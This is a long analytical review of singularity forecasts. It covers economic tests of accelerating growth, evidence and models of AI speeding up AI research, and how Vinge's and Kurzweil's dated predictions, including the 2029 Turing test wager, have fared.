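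The best reply to Thorstad is still Chalmers's point that returns have to hold up only until machines reach superintelligence. Thorstad may be right that nobody has shown why returns should hold up across many orders of magnitude, but machines could still get well past human ability in AI research if returns held up over a much smaller range.

### Nordhaus looks for signs in the economy

In a 2015 paper, which he published in revised form in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus asked what economic statistics should show if a singularity were approaching. He starts from the point that a fast-improving sector does not automatically speed up the whole economy, because overall growth is an average of each sector's growth, weighted by spending. As computing becomes cheaper, overall growth moves towards the pace of computing if people spend a growing share of their income on it, but the slower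 sectors dominate the average if that share shrinks.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to something when its relative price falls. The first route to Nordhaus's singularity requires an elasticity above 1 between information and other products. The second requires an elasticity above 1 between capital and labour in production. Businesses would then replace workers with ever cheaper machines, capital owners' share of income would rise towards 100%, and growth would keep accelerating.

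Nordhaus used seven tests to judge whether a singularity was near, and concluded that it was not. Two tests gave the result a singularity would require, since capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising. But at the rates he measured, the singularity was still about a century or more away. The other five tests failed, including the one for accelerating productivity.

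Later growth figures look much the same. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, American growth stayed on trend from 2002 to 2024, and exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book, and has long argued that official statistics miss much of the improvement in the quality of goods. They probably do, but this would hide an acceleration only if they missed more of the improvement every year.

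Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way when he ran them, but they are much weaker as an early warning. An industry that makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in its first year and 0.8 in its fourth, but 3.2 in its sixth. The tests also measure how well past machines replaced workers, and a machine able to do nearly all human work could replace them much more easily.

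### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, dismissed most of Kurzweil's book but took Moore's law seriously. If chips double in power every two years, they become about 1,000 times more powerful in twenty. Quiggin saw two possible results. Computers might do mostly what they already do, faster and almost for free, and their contribution to growth would shrink towards zero. Or digital technology might take over one industry after another, as it had with music and photography, and make each advance as fast as computing. He thought a few years of economic growth at 70%, his figure for digital communications from about 1990, would make most existing economic calculations irrelevant.

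The result depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, or how much more of it people buy as the price falls. If the price falls about a thousandfold, total spending on computing quadruples with an elasticity of 1.2, stays the same at exactly 1, and falls to a quarter with 0.8. Growth can therefore continue at its usual 3% or so only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, which economists call a knife-edge. Quiggin thought it was slightly above 1. He suggested that it might stay near there because many problems may come to resemble weather forecasting, where each equal improvement requires a multiple of the computing needed for the previous one.

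In *Singularity draft review* (2005), Quiggin noted that change outside computing had become very slow. His copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book to come by steamship. A commenter replied that publishing rights, not technology, had caused the delay. Quiggin was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but unlike most of Kurzweil's critics, he would not rule out unprecedented growth. He thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

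He reissued the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The next month he posted it again under the old title, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), and applied the argument to AI. The price of AI computing is falling fast while demand rises fast, but companies that build data centres need demand to rise faster than prices fall. He wrote that AI will take over the economy if superintelligent agents arrive, but that most of the investment will be lost if AI transforms only some fields, such as coding and mathematics. He found the second outcome a little more plausible, but added that "no one can tell for sure".

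That view is milder than the title of the October reissue suggests. The argument is also more about markets than machines. AI could far surpass people at mathematics and still be a modest share of the economy, and investors could lose their money on a technology that kept improving.

### Sceptics who reject the forecast itself

Strong sceptics can reject the singularity without offering a rival long-range forecast. The philosopher John Searle argued that intelligence depends on biology, which would rule out an intelligence explosion in machines. Margaret Boden, who wrote about AI for decades, thought such forecasting distracted from nearer problems. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years because he distrusted longer forecasts.

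An earlier forecast gives critics of the singularity some support. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, partly from the rate at which coal production doubled. By 1909 he was predicting that the progress of thought would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had a long record of exponential growth but no good reason to expect it to continue for another century.

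The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi went further in 2026 and called claims that AI will surpass people by 2030 "completely baseless". She argued that nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than people, because people do not know how to do it either. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) replies that the same argument would dismiss every forecast of a new technology, since nobody can fully describe an invention before someone makes it. Häggström is right about the general argument, but Hattiangadi's point still counts against anyone who is confident about a particular year.

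Fisher and Severini conclude that believers in a singularity carry a heavy burden of proof, because they must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history follows stable long-term patterns, and that technology will go on growing exponentially. This criticism applies well to Kurzweil but less well to Good, whose argument does not rely on past trends. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion only a 10% chance also has much less to prove than someone who calls it inevitable. Fisher and Severini also worry that if enough powerful companies and governments become convinced that AGI is inevitable and that the first to build it will win, their competition may bring it about.

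## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

As of late 2026, AI is almost certainly speeding up AI research. Evaluators have tested AI systems on research tasks, the leading laboratories have published records of their own work, and outsiders have inspected one of those laboratories. This evidence is much weaker on whether one speed-up will cause the next, which is where Good and Thorstad disagree.

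### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures an AI system's time horizon by giving AI systems and people the same tasks, most of them in software. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. A ten-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for ten hours, or that it could take over any ten hours of an employee's week.

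In METR's original data, published in March 2025, the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and find horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The shorter doubling time means that horizons grow tenfold a year rather than 3.3-fold.

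METR needed the harder tasks because the best systems could already do nearly all of the old ones. Cotra (2026) reported in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also distort the trend.

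Increasing the time a task takes humans by the same factor also does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Steadily improving systems would have moved through that range quickly and appeared to accelerate. But the best systems had reached tasks of about an hour by March 2025, so this cannot easily explain the fast growth since then.

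A bigger worry is that the tasks leave out some kinds of work. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons inferred from general benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The inferred horizons are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary research.

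Even if the acceleration is real, it may not come from a feedback loop. In the loop Good described, the machines' own work keeps raising the growth rate. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months is exponential growth after a single rise in the rate, which companies could have achieved by spending more or finding a better training method. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of ability, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, and computers can check the answers automatically, which suits reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so better training could explain the acceleration on these measures.

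### What the laboratories count

Only evidence from inside the companies can show whether machines are doing that work. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI's agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours for every eight-hour human day, including agents that other agents had launched. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" per human day, but OpenAI measured running time, and some of those hours may produce a valuable experiment while others produce nothing.

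OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such counts, because tasks that resist automation take up more of the researchers' effort as the rest gets faster. Researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but they had much more computing power than in 2025. People still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI nevertheless believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction.

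Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues that the figure is still informative, though others at METR disagree with his analysis. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work that AI cannot speed up, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that AI speeds up some of the other work too, or that engineers now write far more code for each useful result.

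### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small METR team worked at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio.

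That interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models are inconsistent with the idea that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and then continued at the old pace. The public models alone had left that explanation open.

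According to Lorica, METR is confident that the speed-up is not due to faster growth in training compute. It tentatively attributes roughly four-fifths of the present acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The public cannot check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. There is good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but the evidence of how much faster is rough, and most of the evidence that AI is the reason is not public.

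Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace, plausibly due to AI, as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

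Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result (she works there but took no part in the assessment):

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If software used to supply half to two-thirds of the progress and compute grows no faster than before, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
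2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The agreement with Cotra's result is less impressive than it looks, because people judge their own productivity poorly and Cotra's result depends heavily on the second step, in which a threefold speed-up takes nine times the labour. If software research needed only labour, a threefold speed-up would take three times the labour.

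### How strong is the loop?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers drew from the assessment. He finds it clear that full automation of AI research is closer than they had thought. He sees only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that point, and writes that it "still could go either way." Continued acceleration depends on a loop in which more capable AI adds research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Recent experience suggests that the first of these links is much stronger than Davidson had believed, but the other two only somewhat stronger.

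The last link depends on λ, which measures how well research divides among more researchers, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The loop accelerates if the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes its values from a 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which builds on estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill. The central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r = 1.386.

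The usual way to estimate r starts from Jones's equation. Dividing it by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Suppose research effort L has grown at a steady rate $g_L$ and efficiency at a steady rate $g_A$. The right-hand side then stays constant only if $\lambda g_L = \beta g_A$, so

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_L}$$

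An r of 1.386 means that efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. If efficiency grew 28% more slowly than estimated, or effort grew 39% faster, r would be 1 and the loop would no longer accelerate. Errors of that size are easy to make because nobody measures research effort directly, and a headcount misses changes in talent, tools and computing power.

An analyst can estimate only r, the ratio of λ to β, from steady growth. Estimating λ and β separately requires looking at how progress responded when research effort sped up or slowed down. AI research has a short history with few such periods, so the estimates of λ and β are less certain than the estimate of r.

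The estimated λ of 1.40 is also strange, because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones's model keeps λ at or below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and Ord keeps the same limit. Large teams may gain something from specialising, but more likely the estimate for labour includes the effect of something else that grew alongside it, such as computing power for experiments.

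The result depends on whether β changes along with λ. Lowering λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 gives a ratio of 0.99, just below the threshold for an explosion. If the data fix the ratio, β must also fall, to about 0.72, and the explosion still happens but takes 40% longer. A more troubling possibility is that λ partly measures computing power, in which case adding AI researchers without adding chips would bring smaller returns than the historical figures imply.

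### Can more thinking replace more chips?

In their 2025 paper on compute bottlenecks, Whitfill and Wu used data on computing power and research labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily one replaces the other. In their baseline model, the two are substitutes, so plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce chips. In their other model, which accounts for useful experiments having to grow with the largest models, AI labour could not make up for the shortage.

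The table shows why the disagreement matters. It lists how much research output rises when labour grows and computing power stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily labour replaces computing power.

| Labour multiplied by | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
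| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

The three cases look almost the same when labour doubles, but differ by a factor of 15 when it increases a hundredfold. Four companies' past growth is therefore a poor guide to what happens when AI labour becomes abundant, even setting aside any doubts about the data.

Davidson uses the Anthropic result to answer the bottleneck argument. Extra labour had already roughly doubled the pace without any acceleration in compute growth, which should not happen if strong versions of the argument are right. In the table's terms, an elasticity of 0.5 would cap the speed-up of software research at 2, below the 2.5 to 3 that Cotra derives. But the cap rises to 4 if computing power starts with a quarter of the weight instead of half, so a bottleneck could still limit progress a little later. Davidson considers this later bottleneck the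 most plausible version. He adds that some better algorithms may show their advantage only in larger training runs, which AI labour cannot supply on its own.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. OpenAI's records show that when new security rules restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models absorbed about 85% of what this freed. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, so computing power is scarce, but these figures don't measure how much of it a better choice of experiments could save.

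### An explosion with a random date

Li and colleagues treat the central values of λ and β as exact to see what an explosion would look like. With λ − β = 0.39, the growth exponent p is 1.39 and each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, A reaches infinity after 19 months. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the growth rate on the first day, it takes 16.65 months, because growth speeds up during the first doubling. If A starts out growing at 1/4.5 of its value per month, it takes 11.5 months, so the interpretation of the 4.5 figure changes the date by more than seven months.

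In a random version of the model, each improvement multiplies A by a fixed factor and arrives at a random moment, with improvements arriving more often as A grows. The date of the explosion therefore varies. With the same starting growth rate used for the 16.65-month figure, the model's formulas give an average of 17 months and a standard deviation of 2.3 months when each improvement adds 10% to A. When each improvement doubles A, the average is 19 months and the standard deviation is 7 months. As the explosion gets closer, the uncertainty remains the same fraction of the expected time left.

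Uncertainty about the exponent makes the date even harder to predict. Suppose λ − β is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.78. If we ignore random variation in the process itself, the median date is still 16.65 months away, but the explosion has a one-in-ten probability of taking more than 83 months. The average wait is infinite because the wait grows without limit as λ − β approaches zero.

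Li and colleagues state that their figures "are not empirical forecasts of AI development", so they do not predict when a real explosion would happen. The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, that the loop accelerates, and that A starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Li and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays measure neither effective research labour nor r, so they cannot supply the missing evidence.

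A fixed delay before each improvement starts to help with research removes the infinity altogether, however short the delay, which agrees with Ord's result on generation time. If the delay is D, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r in every period of length D:

$$\ln \ln A(t) \approx \frac{\ln r}{D}\, t$$

With r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of software efficiency doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had become a thousand times as efficient would be a million times as efficient about six months later, and a trillion times as efficient about six months after that. This curve has no singularity, but people living through such growth would hardly notice the difference.

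Early detection is hard even under ideal conditions. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement arrive and has to decide whether the improvements are coming at a constant rate or speeding up. The observer already knows the starting rate and how large the acceleration would be. The number of improvements needed is roughly

$$n \approx (12z^2)^{1/3}\,\ell^{-2/3}, \qquad \ell = (\lambda - \beta)\ln(1+h)$$

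where h is the size of each improvement and z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error. With improvements of 10%, the observer needs about 29 of them. In the 17-month example these take 11 months on average, by which time A has grown 16-fold. With improvements of 1%, the observer needs about 129, which take six or seven months, and A has grown less than fourfold. Many small improvements therefore give an earlier warning than a few large ones. Real observers mostly see finished models and published papers, which bundle many small improvements together, and they have to estimate the starting rate as well.

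## How the dated forecasts have fared

Vinge and Kurzweil both attached dates to their forecasts, and several of those dates have now passed.

### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge gave his paper in March 1993, so his thirty-year forecast period ended in March 2023. His first claim was that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive in that time. A reasonable test is whether some machine, network or enhanced person outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including designing better machines. Nothing had passed that test by March 2023.

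A high score on an intelligence test is too weak a standard for judging Vinge's forecast, because he thought it could already be met when he made the forecast in 1993. He believed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

Vinge wrote in the revised version of his paper that superhuman intelligence would be created within thirty years, and that was wrong. In the original he wrote only that people would have the "means" to create it by then, and someone could argue that the world had the means in 2023 and had not yet used them. His wider window, 2005 to 2030, has four years left. He said only that he would be surprised by a date outside it, so an arrival in 2032 would count against his judgement without refuting him.

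Nobody can test Vinge's second claim, that people cannot foresee what follows, until the first comes true. The milder version he defended in 1998 would then hold up if forecasts made before the arrival proved clearly worse than earlier forecasts over the same number of years. The strong version would fail if those forecasts beat guesswork on anything that physics had not already settled. Both tests require people to write down detailed forecasts now. Two of Vinge's other predictions will be easier to check. He said that the change would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and that the event that triggered it might surprise even the researchers responsible.

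### How Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019 scored

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people responded, one of whom rated every statement. A second group worked separately through Youtopia, a volunteering website. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers making 3,078 assessments of 105 statements.

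| Predictions for | Judged by | Statements | Right | In between | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia group | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

For Kurzweil, "right" includes "essentially correct". For the volunteers it includes "weakly true", and their percentages are shares of all the ratings they gave.

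Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains little of the gap between his score and the volunteers'. He rates 12 predictions "essentially correct", meaning likely to come true within a year or two, and if he counted none of them as correct, his score would still be 78%. The volunteers' 42% includes statements that were only weakly true. If Kurzweil's partially correct predictions are counted in the same way, his score is 98%.

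Most of the difference must come from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil marked as correct a prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". His evidence included music players worn on a sleeve and jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets, but a computer carried in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket. His case is better for the prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards. He counts phones, cameras and music players as portable computers, and the full passage describes devices that make calls and give directions.

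How a judge divides the text also affects the score. In one passage Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. This counts as one success out of two, although the true half predicted hardly any change. Some judges may also not have known that a predicted technology existed. Kurzweil made this complaint about critics who had never heard of military displays that project images onto the eye.

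The two volunteer groups differ by 12 percentage points on the same statements, so Kurzweil's accuracy can't be reduced to a single percentage, but both groups scored him far below his own figure. He also had an interest in a high score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* noted that his ventures, including a university that charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training, depended on the credibility of his vision.

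Armstrong calls Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He argues that even 30% is far better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions. That is plausible for the specific predictions, but nobody has worked out what chance would score, or what another well-informed person would have scored in 1999. Many of the predictions also depend on the same developments, so someone who is right about faster chips can score a point each for laptops, phones and supercomputers.

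The scores for 2019 are much worse, with half of all ratings an outright "false". Some of the predictions may only be late. Most describe changes that would be permanent once they happened, so the score should rise if assessors repeat the exercise in 2029.

### Computing, daily life and medicine

Kurzweil did best at forecasting what software would be able to do. A commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that his forecasts of speech recognition, translation apps for ordinary conversation and the wide use of neural networks came true only shortly before 2020, and that the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect them. The same commenter thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology. This is one reader's judgement, not a calculated score, but overestimating hardware is odd for a forecaster whose method starts from it. He was wrong, for example, that carbon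 nanotubes would replace silicon by 2019. He also expected a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second in 2009, but by his own account IBM was due to switch one on in 2012.

Kurzweil's predictions about daily life include some of his worst failures. The 2019 volunteers unanimously judged five statements false, all of them about virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and fully convincing artificial touch. Other predictions depended more on what people wanted than on what machines could do. He expected most teaching and meetings to take place remotely by 2019. The technology existed, but most people preferred to meet in person until the pandemic of 2020 forced them apart. The two best-scoring statements were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a political problem despite strong encryption.

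In 2001 Kurzweil expected medicine to reach longevity escape velocity within ten years. He said medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy each year, but American life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years annually. He now expects escape velocity in 2032, 21 years after his original deadline.

### The wager on 2029

Since 2002 Kurzweil has had a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who says that no computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. They put up $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules for a trial:

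1. Three judges interview four candidates by text, a computer and three people. Each interview lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours in all.
2. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
3. Each judge ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

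The candidates may invent their life histories. A committee with one member from each side and one who holds a middle position picks the judges, and the rules don't bar it from choosing experts.

A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass, which could decide the bet. Suppose the imitation is perfect, so that judges rank the candidates at random and call only the one they rank lowest a machine. The computer then has a 9/16, or 56%, chance of passing a single trial. Over three trials, it has a 92% chance of passing at least one, a 59% chance of passing at least two, and an 18% chance of passing all three.

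Language models already pass much shorter tests. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), a judge chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, but only 36% of the time without that role. In a 15-minute version, they chose GPT-5, playing the same role, 59% of the time. Most judges made small talk, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games. Jones and Bergen accept that tests with expert judges, or tests lasting an hour or more, might be harder to pass.

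Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit and ran the test in Finnish, which they expected to make it harder for ChatGPT 5.2. The games took between 30 and 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were unsure. This test is closer to the wager, but the judges asked only about five questions each and were answering another judge's questions at the same time. With so few games, judges who would be right two-thirds of the time could also have produced this result. Many of the judges in the study took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human and were usually wrong. Those who probed for known weaknesses of language models did better, so expert judges might too.

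An untimed test in New Zealand had almost the opposite result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo fooled only one judge in 37 games, and they called it premature to claim that language models had passed the test. They suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes. But the Finnish games also had no time limit and used a model several generations newer, so progress in the models probably explains more of the difference.

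None of these tests comes close to two hours of questioning per candidate by judges whom Kapor's side helped to choose. Forecasters on the site Metaculus still favoured Kurzweil. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question about the wager, stood at 85% in October 2025, with 525 people taking part. A related question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test had a median date of May 2029, which implies a probability not far above one half by the end of that year. The outcome may therefore depend as much on how demanding the committee makes the test as on further progress in AI.

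Kurzweil has not claimed victory early. In 2014, the organisers of a five-minute Turing test announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed and expected a long period of dubious claims. He is more flexible about a late pass. In a film he made about the singularity, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033, and Kurzweil asks who would then have been right about the future. Kapor would be right about the date, though Kurzweil would be right that a machine could pass at all.

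### Late 2026 and the claim about AGI

Kurzweil's current forecast for 2029 is AI that can do everything any human can do. A computer could win the bet without meeting that standard. Results from late 2026 give a better idea of how far away such AI is.

The most impressive AI results are in mathematics. In September OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, which solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Li and colleagues describe 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal OpenAI model, released on 6 October. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. AI can therefore beat the best people at some of the hardest intellectual work. But mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a finished proof, and many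 of the manuscripts had no such check. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence of how well AI can do law, management or any other work where nobody can quickly establish who was right.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gain undermines the argument that language models can handle only what resembles their training data, but it does not show that they can learn a job over several months, as a new employee does.

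Robots are further behind. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, but this was a proof of concept for one kind of task. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid in ten different tasks. The best model, again GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. If "everything" includes plumbing and nursing, AI has much further to go in three years than the mathematics suggests.

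Kurzweil complained in 2010 that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. That criticism is now very hard to defend for intellectual work. Whether he is right about 2029 depends a good deal on whether he means to include physical work.

### The population curve that reached its date

Extending the recent gains to 2029 assumes that whatever produced them will keep working. The classic example of how that assumption can fail is the hyperbola that von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted to population growth in 1960. The curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, which was three weeks ago.

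In the form that Li and colleagues give, the curve makes population inversely proportional to the time left before the final date, t\*. With 3 billion people in 1960 and 67 years to go, that is roughly

$$N = \frac{200 \text{ billion}}{t^* - t}, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{1}{t^* - t}$$

with time in years. The second equation gives the growth rate, which has to keep rising: 1.5% a year in 1960, 3% in 1993 and 100% with a year to go.

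For 1993 the formula gives 5.9 billion people, close to the real figure of about 5.6 billion. But population was growing by about 1.5% a year, half the rate the curve required. The total was still close because it had built up over centuries, so checking it alone would not have shown that the process behind the curve had already stopped.

For most of history, more people meant more food and better techniques, which kept more children alive. Once people chose smaller families, the extra resources no longer led to more people.

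Tracking the growth rate gives an earlier warning than tracking the total, and knowing which step in the feedback loop could fail helps even more. For AI, the most doubtful step is whether more research labour leads to better models.

### Forecasts that disagree now

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, he expected it to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, as he explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave much later dates in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

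Surveys of experts give even later dates. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), but the field has changed a great deal since then.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | AI can do everything that any human can do | 2029 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
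| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Researchers in 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Researchers in 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

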